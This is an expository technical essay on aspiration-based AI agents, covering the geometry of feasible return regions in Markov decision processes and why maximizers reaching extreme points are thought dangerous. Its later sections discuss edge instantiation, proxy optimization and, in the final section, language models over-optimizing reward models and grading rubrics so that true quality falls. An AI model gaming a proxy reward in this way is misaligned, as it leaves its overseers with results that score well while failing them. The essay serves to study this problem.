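# Placing aspiration sets away from the boundary of the feasible return region

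## Aspirations, expected returns and the region an agent can reach

An aspiration-based agent is a decision-making program whose task is to bring the expected values of one or more quantities, such as the apples in the house and the money left in a purse, into a region of acceptable values. Any behavior that does this counts as success, and the task does not rank one success above another. In most work on planning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error), the agent's task is instead to maximize a single number, the reward.

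The aspiration set can lie well inside the range of results the agent can achieve, or at the edge of that range. Stating this choice exactly requires some decision theory and a little geometry.

### The environment and what the agent counts

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a finite Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finitely many states and actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The main technical source on aspiration-based agents is *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). In its version, an episode starts in a fixed state and stops at a terminal one, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. Adding a clock to the description of the state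 makes any process with a time limit meet this last condition.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It may use memory of what happened earlier. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation.

The MDP has d evaluation metrics instead of a reward. An evaluation metric is any quantity the task refers to, such as a room's temperature, and more of it need not be better. Each step changes the metrics, and the sum of these changes over an episode is the Total, a vector with one entry per metric. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different Totals in different episodes. The policy's expected Total is called its return vector here. One computes it backwards from the terminal states, where the expected future Total is zero. In any earlier state, the expected future Total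 is the immediate change plus the successor's expected future Total, averaged over the possible successors of each action and then over the actions, using the policy's probabilities.

A policy with an expected Total of three apples may never yield exactly three apples. An expected Total can also be a probability: when a metric increases by one if a certain event happens and otherwise stays the same, its expected Total is the probability of that event. Dima and colleagues point out that an aspiration can therefore require good outcomes to be likely and bad ones to be rare. For example, a delivery robot could be required to deliver the parcel with probability at least 0.95 and to keep the probability of breaking a vase at or below 0.01.

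### Maximizing, satisficing and aspiring

*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a write-up of an early internship project on these agents, uses an apple harvest to distinguish three kinds of goal. A maximizer harvests as many apples as it can. A satisficer, a term that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, harvests at least some target number. An aspiring agent makes the expected harvest equal to the target. If the target is ten, a policy that always harvests ten thousand apples meets the satisficer's goal but badly misses the aspiring agent's. The write-up repeats the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. This works for "at least ten" because the acceptable range extends to the largest feasible harvest. It fails for "ten in expectation" or "between eight and twelve in expectation", provided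 the orchard holds more apples than the goal allows.

With d metrics instead of one, the range becomes a convex set in d dimensions, called the aspiration set. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. In an example from Dima and colleagues, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the conditions are o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. A maximizer would need an exchange rate between oranges, apples and euros, whereas here the shape of the set captures whatever trade-offs the buyer cares about. Seven oranges and three apples for nine euros meet the conditions, and so do ten apples for ten euros. The task gives the agent no reason to prefer the cheaper basket, so a buyer who cares about the one-euro difference has to specify a different set.

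The proposal to build agents this way comes from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, with volunteers from the training programs AI Safety Camp and SPAR and interns from French universities. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* explains the team's reasons. The team assumes that highly capable general AI may be coming whether or not anyone wants it, and doubts that anybody can write down an objective that would be safe for such a system to maximize. People have never agreed on what such an objective should contain. Even if they did, it would be very hard to make the objective computable and to check that a machine follows it. The team concludes that researchers should look for designs without an objective function.

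SatisfIA's project page gives the example of a system that manages the climate. The system's task should be to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world economic output, rather than to maximize some formula based on temperature and output. A range is typically easier to hit than a maximum, so the agent has several ways to do it, and its designers can have it choose among them using separate safety criteria. This is meant to help the agent avoid edge instantiation, which is fulfilling a goal in an extreme form that its author never meant.

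A range usually leaves an agent more options than a maximum, almost as a matter of geometry. It is less certain that the agent will use those options well, because that depends on safety criteria that the aspiration itself does not supply. The SatisfIA team acknowledges this uncertainty, describing its work as exploratory and treating its ban on maximizing any function of the state or history of the world as a working hypothesis.

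The project began with agents that use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected return of each action. A maximizer only needs the best action to have the highest estimate, even if the estimates are far off. An agent that aims at a value needs accurate estimates, because it uses them to work out how often to take each action and what to aim for next. In the experiments of *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the method looked promising on repeated choices among slot machines but did worse in more complex environments. Heitzig then turned to planning, where the agent has a model of its environment and can calculate the values. This led to the 2024 paper, whose algorithm provably fulfills the aspiration if the model is correct and the aspiration set contains at least one reachable point.

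Convex targets for expected measurements predate the project. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a grid world to keep its path short, rarely hit a rock and spread its visits almost evenly over the grid. They treated these goals as a single task, moving a vector of expected measurements into a convex set. Their method approaches the set over many rounds of learning, whereas Dima and colleagues compute a policy that meets the target from the start.

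### The feasible region

The feasible region of a state s, written V(s), is the set of all return vectors that some policy can reach from s. An agent starting in s can fulfill an aspiration exactly when the aspiration set intersects V(s).

The feasible region is convex because a policy may randomize. If one policy has return vector v and another has w, an agent that chooses between them at the start, following the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, has return vector pv + (1 − p)w. As p goes from 0 to 1, this vector covers the line segment between v and w.

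An action has a feasible region too. Write Q(s,a) for the return vectors still within reach once the agent has committed itself to action a in state s but has not yet seen the outcome. The two kinds of region determine each other, working back from the end of the episode:

- Q(s,a) is the average of the successors' regions, each shifted by the change in the metrics on the way there and weighted by its probability.
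- V(s) is the set of all mixtures of points from the regions Q(s,a) of the available actions.

Suppose that a bus reaches a market half the time. At the market, the agent can attain any point in a square of side 6 with one corner at (0,0), and if the bus fails, the agent goes home with (0,0). The feasible region for taking the bus is then a square of side 3 with one corner at (0,0), so the agent cannot promise an expected Total of (5,5) before boarding, although it can after reaching the market. An agent therefore has to revise its aspiration as it goes when outcomes depend on chance. Dima and colleagues give it a state-aspiration, which it holds on arriving in a state, and an action-aspiration, which it holds between choosing an action and seeing the result.

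The feasible region is a polytope, a convex body with flat sides and finitely many corners. This follows from the properties of the occupancy measure, which lists for every state and action the expected number of times in an episode that the policy takes that action in that state. The entries cannot be negative, and the agent must leave each non-terminal state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the episode as entering the initial state once. These are finitely many linear conditions, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. The return vector is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the average change in the metrics that the action causes in that state. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) also writes expected returns this way, as a dot product of occupancies and rewards. The calculation is linear, and linear maps take polytopes to polytopes, so the feasible region is a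 polytope too.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for episodes of fixed length, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the counterpart for processes that run forever and are judged by average cost per step. However, *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) gives an MDP with deterministic transitions whose reachable set is not a polytope. That process can run forever, and its two payoffs are discounted at different rates. The problem does not arise for finite episodes with undiscounted sums, which is the case that matters here.

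The linear map discards a lot of information. An MDP with a hundred states and four actions in each has four hundred occupancies, and with two metrics the map reduces them to a single point in the plane. Policies that behave very differently can share a return vector, so its position in the region may reveal little about what the agent does.

### One decision, five actions

In a small example with two metrics, the agent makes a single decision, and each of five actions leads with certainty to one Total: (0,0), (6,0), (0,6), (6,6) or (3,3). A policy assigns a probability to each action. Without randomizing, the agent can reach only these five points. If it randomizes, its expected Total can be any point in the square with corners (0,0), (6,0), (0,6) and (6,6), so this square is the feasible region. The action with Total (3,3) doesn't enlarge the region because the other four actions can already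 produce that point in expectation.

Now let the aspiration be the single point (3,3), the center. The agent can meet it by taking the middle action with certainty. It can also toss a fair coin between (0,0) and (6,6), which averages 3 in both metrics. Or it can draw one of the four corners with probability 1/4 each. In each metric, two corners have a 0 and two have a 6, so the average is again 3.

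These policies have the same return vector but different distributions of outcomes. The middle action delivers (3,3) every time. The coin toss always misses the target by 3 in both metrics, either too high in both or too low in both. The uniform draw also always misses by 3 in each metric, but the direction of the miss in one metric is independent of the direction in the other. Infinitely many other policies have the same expected return. A policy has expected Total (3,3) whenever it gives (0,0) and (6,6) equal probability, gives (6,0) and (0,6) equal probability, and gives the remaining probability to the middle action.

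Suppose next that the agent's instructions accept a small square of side 2 instead of a point. The square could be in the middle of the region, with both metrics between 2 and 4, or in the upper right corner, with both between 4 and 6. Both squares are feasible, and the guarantee of Dima and colleagues covers either. Sometimes the task determines the position, since a household that needs ten pieces of fruit needs ten wherever that number falls in the feasible range. Often, though, whoever writes the instructions has some choice, and in a longer episode the algorithm has to place a new aspiration in a new region after every step. We then need to know what the agent gains or loses when the set is kept away from the edge. This is hard to answer because the coin toss between (0,0) and (6,6) has an expected return at the center of the region but uses only the corners.

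## Which policies reach the corners, the faces and the interior

With several metrics, only maximizers reach the boundary of the feasible region, but some boundary points require randomization, and some deterministic policies reach the interior. The common claim that only deterministic maximizers reach the boundary, and that an agent with an interior target has to randomize, is therefore right about maximizing but wrong about determinism. The claim is plausible because, with a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. SatisfIA's glossary likewise describes a maximizer as an agent that searches for the "typically unique" action with the highest expected value.

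Here, a maximizer is a policy that makes the expected value of some weighted sum of the metrics as large as any policy can. The weights may be negative, but not all zero. A policy that spends as little money as possible is therefore a maximizer, with weight −1 on money and 0 on everything else. SatisfIA prefers to define the word by how the agent computes its choice, because any choice maximizes some function that can be found afterwards. Allowing only weighted sums of the task's own metrics also avoids this problem, but it counts some agents as maximizers even though they never run a maximization. For example, an aspiration-based agent in the five-action example has to behave exactly as a maximizer would if its aspiration is the single point (6,6).

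### The boundary

We assume for now that the region has full dimension, so with two metrics it is a solid polygon and not a line segment. Since the region is a polytope, it consists of the points x that satisfy finitely many inequalities of the form w·x ≤ b, where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. For the square in the five-action example, these inequalities are x₁ ≤ 6, x₂ ≤ 6, −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0.

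If a policy's return vector v satisfies every inequality strictly, then v is an interior point, because one can move a little way from it in any direction without violating any of them. So if v is on the boundary, it must satisfy at least one inequality with equality, say w·v = b. Every feasible return vector u then has w·u ≤ b = w·v. Since the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, the policy that reached v maximizes the expected sum of returns weighted by w.

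The points with w·x = b form a supporting hyperplane, which is a line when there are two metrics and a plane when there are three. It touches the region at v, and the whole region lies on one side of it. A general theorem guarantees such a hyperplane for any convex set, and *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* relies on this theorem for regions with curved edges. The argument depends only on the policy's return vector, so it covers every policy that reaches the boundary.

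In the example, only x₁ ≤ 6 holds with equality for a policy that reaches (6,3). This policy maximizes the first metric and gives the second no weight. At (6,6), two inequalities hold with equality, and the policy is a maximizer for any non-negative weights with at least one positive, such as (1,0), (1,1) or (2,5). A policy that reaches the corner (0,0) is also a maximizer, for weights such as (−1,−1). Work on Pareto fronts, such as that of Luo and Pappas, covers only the part of the boundary where one metric cannot improve unless another gets worse. An aspiration-based agent has no preferred direction for its metrics, so the whole boundary matters for it.

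Each vertex of the feasible region is the return vector of a deterministic policy without memory. Lemma 1 of Dima and colleagues states that the region is the convex hull of these policies' return vectors, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. A vertex must be one of these vectors because it is not a mixture of other points in the region.

The proof has three steps. First, for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return vector, so memory does not enlarge the region. Second, a polytope is the convex hull of its vertices, and each vertex maximizes some weighted sum of the returns. Third, an agent can maximize a weighted sum without randomizing, by working backwards from the end of the episode and picking one best action in each state.

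The choice of weights matters in the last step. With weights (1,0), the actions (6,0) and (6,6) tie, and the backward calculation could return either. With weights (1,1), the action (6,6) has a weighted sum of 12 and no other action gets above 6. Every vertex of a polytope has weights that single it out in this way, but a corner may have no such weights when the region has infinitely many corners. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* contains a region with a corner at (1,2) whose only supporting line also runs through another corner, (0,2), so breaking the tie requires a second weighted sum. Deterministic policies still reach every corner in that region, although in general they may need memory.

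A randomizing policy can sometimes reach a vertex too. An agent could make all its random draws before the episode starts and write down what it will do in each situation, so a randomizing policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic ones. Its return vector is the average of theirs, and this average is a vertex only if every deterministic policy in the lottery reaches that vertex. Only one of the five actions has Total (6,6), so the agent must take it with certainty to reach (6,6). If a sixth action had the same Total, the agent could randomize between the two with any probabilities.

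Metrics in tasks seldom look like random numbers, so such ties need not be rare. For example, an agent that counts only apples and euros can walk to the shop on either side of the street without changing either metric. Even at a vertex, it may still have many choices that don't affect its metrics.

**Faces.** The lottery argument also applies between the corners. Suppose a policy reaches a point v on the face where w·x = b, the highest value that any policy can reach. If the policy is a lottery over other policies, its weighted sum is an average of theirs. None of theirs exceeds b, so the average equals b only if they all do. An agent may therefore randomize to reach a point inside a face, but only among policies that each maximize the same weighted sum.

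Only one policy reaches (6,3). The agent needs an expected first metric of 6, so it can use only the actions (6,0) and (6,6), and it must choose each with probability 1/2 to average 3 in the second metric. No deterministic policy reaches (6,3), so the claim that only deterministic policies reach the boundary is false. But randomizing is not always necessary on a face. If another action had Total (6,3), the agent could take it.

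In longer problems, an agent can reach any point on an edge by randomizing in a single state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for almost all choices of transition probabilities and rewards, neighboring vertices of the Pareto front come from deterministic policies that differ in just one state. Luo and Pappas obtain a similar result for processes that run forever. A point inside a higher-dimensional face may require the agent to randomize in as many states as there are metrics.

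Luo and Pappas also calculate how often the agent should take each of the two actions. Suppose that one policy visits the critical state three times as often as the other. To reach the midpoint of the edge, the agent has to take the first policy's action on three visits out of four. If an episode never returns to an earlier state, the two policies reach the critical state equally often, because they agree until they get there. The agent then reaches the midpoint by taking each action with probability one half.

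### The interior

Every point close enough to an interior point v is also feasible. So for any weights w and a small enough step ε > 0, the point v + εw is feasible, and its weighted sum is w·v + ε(w₁² + … + w_d²). This is larger than w·v unless all the weights are zero, so a policy that reaches an interior point maximizes no weighted sum of the metrics with nonzero weights. For example, the best corner for weights (w₁, w₂) has a weighted sum 3(|w₁| + |w₂|) higher than that of the center, (3,3).

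This result depends on which metrics the task includes. Suppose the designers of the five-action example add a third metric that is 1 for the middle action and 0 for the other four. The feasible region becomes a pyramid with the old square as its base and (3,3,1) as its apex. An agent that takes the middle action is now at a vertex and maximizes the third metric, although its behavior has not changed. An interior policy therefore doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the listed metrics, but it may still maximize an unlisted quantity or some other function of the listed metrics.

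Every interior point also has at least one policy that reaches it and gives every available action positive probability in every state the agent can get to. This comes close to the hoped-for result that an agent with an interior target has many options.

Let u be the return vector of the uniform policy, which takes all available actions with equal probability, and let v be a target in the interior of the feasible region. If u = v, the uniform policy already reaches the target. Otherwise, because v is in the interior, the line from u to v can continue slightly past v to another feasible point v′, which some policy reaches. Then v = λu + (1 − λ)v′ for some λ with 0 < λ < 1. Return vectors are linear in occupancy measures, so mixing the occupancy measures of the two policies in the same proportions gives a policy with return vector v. This policy takes every available action in every reachable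 state with positive probability, because the uniform policy does.

The last step is to turn the mixed occupancy measure back into a policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) uses the fact that a policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure in every state it visits. The probability of an action in a state is the share of visits to that state on which the agent takes the action. All these shares are positive here, which completes the proof.

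For a target of (5,4) in the five-action example, the uniform policy has return vector (3,3), and the line from there through (5,4) leaves the square at (6,4.5), so λ = 1/3. The resulting policy takes (6,6) with probability 17/30, (6,0) with probability 7/30, and each of the other three actions with probability 1/15. Its expected Total is (5,4).

Conversely, if a policy gives every action positive probability, its return vector is never on the boundary. Viewed as a lottery over deterministic memoryless policies, such a policy includes all of them. If its return vector were on a face, all of their return vectors would be on that face, and by Lemma 1 so would the whole region. A return vector is therefore interior exactly when some policy that uses every action reaches it. This is a case of a general rule in convex geometry that a linear map sends the relative interior of a convex set onto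 the relative interior of its image. Here the map takes occupancy measures to return vectors.

Close to the boundary, giving every action a positive probability is worth little, because some of those probabilities can be tiny. With a target of (5.94, 3), the agent can give a combined probability of at most one percent to the two actions that contribute nothing to the first metric. The target's position therefore limits how evenly a policy can spread its choices, as measured by its entropy.

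### Deterministic policies in the interior

The agent might not follow a policy that uses every action, even if one exists. The middle action is deterministic, and its return vector (3,3) is the point of the square farthest from the boundary.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from the SatisfIA project, shows the same thing in another example, a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take public transportation, which gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Its five deterministic plans yield 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 apples in expectation. The feasible region is the interval from 0 to 6, so three of the plans are in the interior. One of these, walking to the market and buying a single pack, always yields three apples.

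With one metric, the region has only two endpoints. Unless there are ties, all but two of the deterministic policies lie between them, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states where the agent has a choice. The common claim is therefore wrong about most deterministic policies in this case.

Occupancy measures explain why this happens. In the five-action example, an occupancy measure is a list of five probabilities that add up to one, and the five deterministic policies are the vertices of the polytope of all such lists. The map to return vectors flattens this four-dimensional polytope into a square, which has only four corners, so the remaining vertex lands in the center. Luo and Pappas state that, in general, each vertex of the return region comes from a vertex of the occupancy polytope, but a vertex of the polytope need not map to a vertex of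 the region.

### How many policies a mixture needs

When no deterministic policy hits the target, the agent can mix several deterministic policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 points of that set. Together with Lemma 1, this means that with d metrics an agent never has to mix more than d + 1 deterministic policies. If a mixture contains more, the policies' return vectors satisfy a linear relation that lets the agent shift probability among them without changing the average return. It can do this until one policy's probability reaches zero, drop that policy, and repeat until at most d + 1 remain.

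Luo and Pappas point out that any point on a face of dimension k can be reached by mixing at most k + 1 policies, so d policies are enough anywhere on the boundary. In the example, (3,3) takes one policy and (6,3) takes two. The point (5,4) takes three, because no mixture of two of the five actions gives it. One mixture that works is (6,6) with probability 2/3 and (6,0) and (0,0) with probability 1/6 each.

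*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* extends the bound to a much wider class of payoffs and uses the example of a commuter during a rail strike to show why mixing is needed. The commuter can cycle or wait for a train that is often late. The goals are to arrive on time with probability above 90 percent and to keep the average journey below 27 time units. No deterministic plan achieves both, but a lottery between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling does.

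With one metric, mixing two policies is enough to hit any feasible target in expectation. In the SatisfIA post, the agent follows the maximizing policy with probability p and the minimizing policy otherwise, where p is the target's relative position in the feasible interval. If the robot wants 2.5 apples out of a possible 6, it buys two packs with probability p = 5/12 and otherwise stays at home. The post uses this method to prove that the target is feasible but rejects it as a way to act, because randomizing between extremes could be catastrophic.

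### Flat regions

The feasible region may have fewer dimensions than there are metrics. If the agent in the example loses the actions (6,0) and (0,6), the remaining Totals are (0,0), (3,3) and (6,6), and the region shrinks from a square to its diagonal. The region is also a line if apples always cost one euro each and the two metrics are apples bought and euros spent.

A segment in the plane has no interior in the ordinary sense, since a small step to the side leaves it. Every point on the diagonal is therefore a boundary point, and every policy is a maximizer. With weights (1,−1), the weighted sum is zero whatever the agent does, so being a maximizer doesn't distinguish one policy from another.

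The earlier statements hold again if we use the relative interior and ignore weighted sums that are the same for all policies. The relative interior consists of the points that have room in every direction within the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the region. For the diagonal, it is the whole segment except (0,0) and (6,6). The middle action is in the relative interior and maximizes no weighted sum that varies between policies. A uniform draw from the three remaining actions also reaches (3,3). Carathéodory's bound falls to one more than the dimension of the region.

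Dima and colleagues' algorithm uses simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and assumes that they have full dimension. They note that this almost surely holds if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences, but late in an episode there may be too few. If the agent has only n deterministic policies left, the region has at most n − 1 dimensions, so with three metrics and a final choice between two actions it is at most a line segment. At a terminal state it is a single point, which is its own relative interior.

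## Why extreme points are thought dangerous

Maximizers end up on the boundary of the feasible region. This is thought dangerous because a task's metrics may omit or misjudge some of what people care about, in which case a maximizer may improve those metrics while making everything else worse. The geometry alone does not make the boundary bad. If a household really wants to spend as little as possible, it should be pleased with an agent that reaches the lower end of the range.

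### Edge instantiation

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Edge instantiation*, an entry on the online encyclopedia Arbital last edited in 2016, that on many kinds of problem the best-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions. Someone who pictures an ordinary outcome and writes down an objective that seems to favor it may therefore get a very unnatural version of that outcome, or something else entirely.

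Yudkowsky's main example concerns the researcher Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making as many faces as possible requires making each one as small as possible, and faces that small no longer resemble what Hibbard had in mind. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Ambiguity about what counts as a smile would not have this effect by itself. A random choice among everything that counts might be surprising, but maximization leads to the strange cases systematically.

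Edge instantiation is narrower than Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's law applies to a student who copies answers to get a passing mark, because copying weakens the link between marks and knowledge, but a passing mark is not extreme. In the smiley-face example, the problem comes entirely from pushing the count of faces to an extreme. The count may be perfectly accurate, and for moderate numbers it may even be a reasonable guide to happiness.

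Yudkowsky expects simple repairs not to solve the problem. Suppose an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its score increases with the amount of water. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build other machines that do the flooding. If the owner instead gives it a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, it can raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Even an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 could flood the workshop, because flooding meets that threshold and some internal step that ranks plans by another criterion, such as disk space, might favor it.

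These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents it as a hypothesis that the problem resists repair. His solution space contains whole plans with all their consequences, so it is much larger than the feasible region of a task with a few metrics. The number of smiley faces could be one of those metrics, and a maximizer would take it to the end of its range, but the feasible region would not show the size of the faces, which is not a metric. To conclude that the ends of the region are dangerous, one needs a reason why raising the listed metrics should lower the unlisted ones.

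### Attributes that the objective omits

Competition for resources is one reason extreme points are thought dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The person can describe only some of them to a robot, which improves a proxy objective that depends on those attributes alone. Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them draw on shared resources. Formally, a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

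Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is costly to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy in simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can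 drop below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. Setting all four attributes to 5 gives a true utility of 20.

The argument depends on the resource assumption. If an agent can improve the listed attributes without using resources the others depend on, maximizing the proxy doesn't have to harm the others. Even if the omitted attributes do fall to their minimum, that minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a second theorem with a further condition, that for every level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Under this condition, gains in some attributes cannot make up for an unlimited fall in another. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any such proxy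 eventually brings utility below any chosen level if and only if the condition holds.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute may be unable to fall far enough. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are at least zero and satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3,3), but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if the world starts at (2,2). The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

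Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then leave the world worse off than it started. The start at (3,3) meets this condition, but the start at (2,2) does not. This is a more convincing account of the danger because it depends on the current state rather than on how low an attribute could go. However, Neth points out that it concerns only the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

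The best states in these examples are on the boundary too. Neth's optimum, at x = y ≈ 3.32, uses all the resources, and so does the equal split in the content example. The proxy leads to the wrong part of the boundary. If the recommender had to make revenue and engagement sum to 10, it could still reach the equal split, but it could also reduce diversity and well-being to zero.

### A shopper with the wrong values

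The objective can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. The SatisfIA team studied this case with a model in which an agent shops for a household. The household's utility is the sum of cⱼ log xⱼ over all goods, where xⱼ is the amount of good j the agent buys and cⱼ measures how much the household values that good. The best plan is to spend the whole budget and give each good a share equal to its value cⱼ divided by the sum of all the values. An agent with wrong estimates of the values splits the budget according to those estimates instead.

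In the team's example with two goods, the true values are 3 and 6, so the household should spend a third of its money on the first good. The agent's estimates are 0.2 and 1.2, so it spends only a seventh. This loses about 1.03 units of utility, the equivalent of losing 11 percent of the budget. In general, the loss equals the sum of the true values multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated shares, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. As the estimate for one good approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

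This unlimited loss comes from the logarithm, which makes it infinitely bad to have none of even one good, so the model assumes from the start that the corners are terrible. The true and estimated optima both divide the money among all the goods. An agent that maximized a weighted sum of the amounts would usually spend everything on one good.

The team also tested whether plans with higher estimated utility are still better on average. It drew values, errors and shopping plans at random, and ranked the plans by estimated and by true utility. When the errors were moderate, true utility rose with estimated rank all the way to the top, so choosing the top-ranked plan was the best policy. When the team tripled the spread of the errors (on a logarithmic scale), true utility rose until about the 95th percentile of estimated rank and then fell sharply. The decline was stronger with fewer goods and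 with goods of similar value. The team expects it to disappear if the agent knows how large its errors tend to be and allows for them.

In a second model, the agent learns what a person wants from an imperfect ranking of only 20 example states. In each of 100 simulations, the team compared the learned utility with the true utility on 1,000 other states. In about a quarter of the simulations, the state the agent rated highest was among the worst fifth by true utility, which is slightly more often than for a state picked at random. It was among the best tenth about equally often. In this model, choosing the extreme of a poorly learned objective therefore often led to very good results and often to very bad ones.

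### The turn at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall as an agent gets better at maximizing a proxy. An occupancy measure lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. Every reward function is linear on this polytope, so it has a direction of fastest increase. Steepest ascent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and the researchers expect most training methods to follow roughly this path.

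With a single decision and three actions, the polytope is a triangle containing every way to divide the probability among the actions. Let the proxy rewards of actions A, B and C be 10, 8 and 0, and let the true rewards be 4, 10 and 0. An agent that starts with equal probabilities has an expected proxy reward of 6 and an expected true reward of 4.67. Steepest ascent moves probability from C to the other two, with A gaining twice as much as B. When C reaches zero, the agent is at the edge of the triangle, with probability 5/9 on A and 4/9 on B. The proxy reward has risen to 9.11 and the true reward to 6.67. The agent can now raise the proxy further only by moving probability from B to A. When A has all the probability, the proxy reward is 10 but the true reward is 4, which is less than at the start.

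The same happens in larger polytopes. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises while the path is in the interior. At the boundary the path has to turn, and the true reward may fall along the new direction. Each later turn brings the same risk, and after every turn the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance.

To find out how common such drops are, the researchers generated grid worlds, grid worlds with a cliff, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and trees. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, set a share of the values to zero, and used one function as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimized each proxy at many levels of pressure, from nearly random behavior to nearly full maximization. In 19.3 percent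 of the 30,400 data points, the true reward was lower at full pressure than its highest value at lower pressure.

This percentage depends on how the researchers sampled. It counts drops of any size, and some of the proxies were very close to the true reward, so it is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Drops still occurred in many kinds of environment that nobody had designed to produce them, although maximizing a random imperfect proxy usually did not cause a drop.

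This geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, some possible true reward within that angle starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The agent should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the three-action example, θ is about 47.5 degrees and the rule stops the agent at the edge, with a true reward of 6.67. If the true reward had been identical to the proxy, the agent would have lost 0.89 of reward unnecessarily by following the rule.

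In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against the worst case. When it stops the agent, nearly all the rewards that the designers consider possible would still have increased. The guarantee also requires a correct bound on the angle. If the designers choose θ too small, the result may in the worst case be as bad as with no rule.

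This work gives only limited support to interior aspirations. Its polytope differs from the feasible region of returns, and a corner of the polytope can land in the center of that region, as the middle action does in the five-action example. Keeping the return vector away from the boundary therefore doesn't keep the policy away from the faces where the path turns. The rule also limits how hard the agent optimizes without choosing an interior target, and in the three-action example it stops exactly on the boundary.

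### Over-optimization in language models

Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, as a proxy for human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the trained model's divergence from its starting point and then declined.

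The pattern also appears when the proxy is a written list of grading criteria. In one run of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained on medical questions and tested on a different set of them. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

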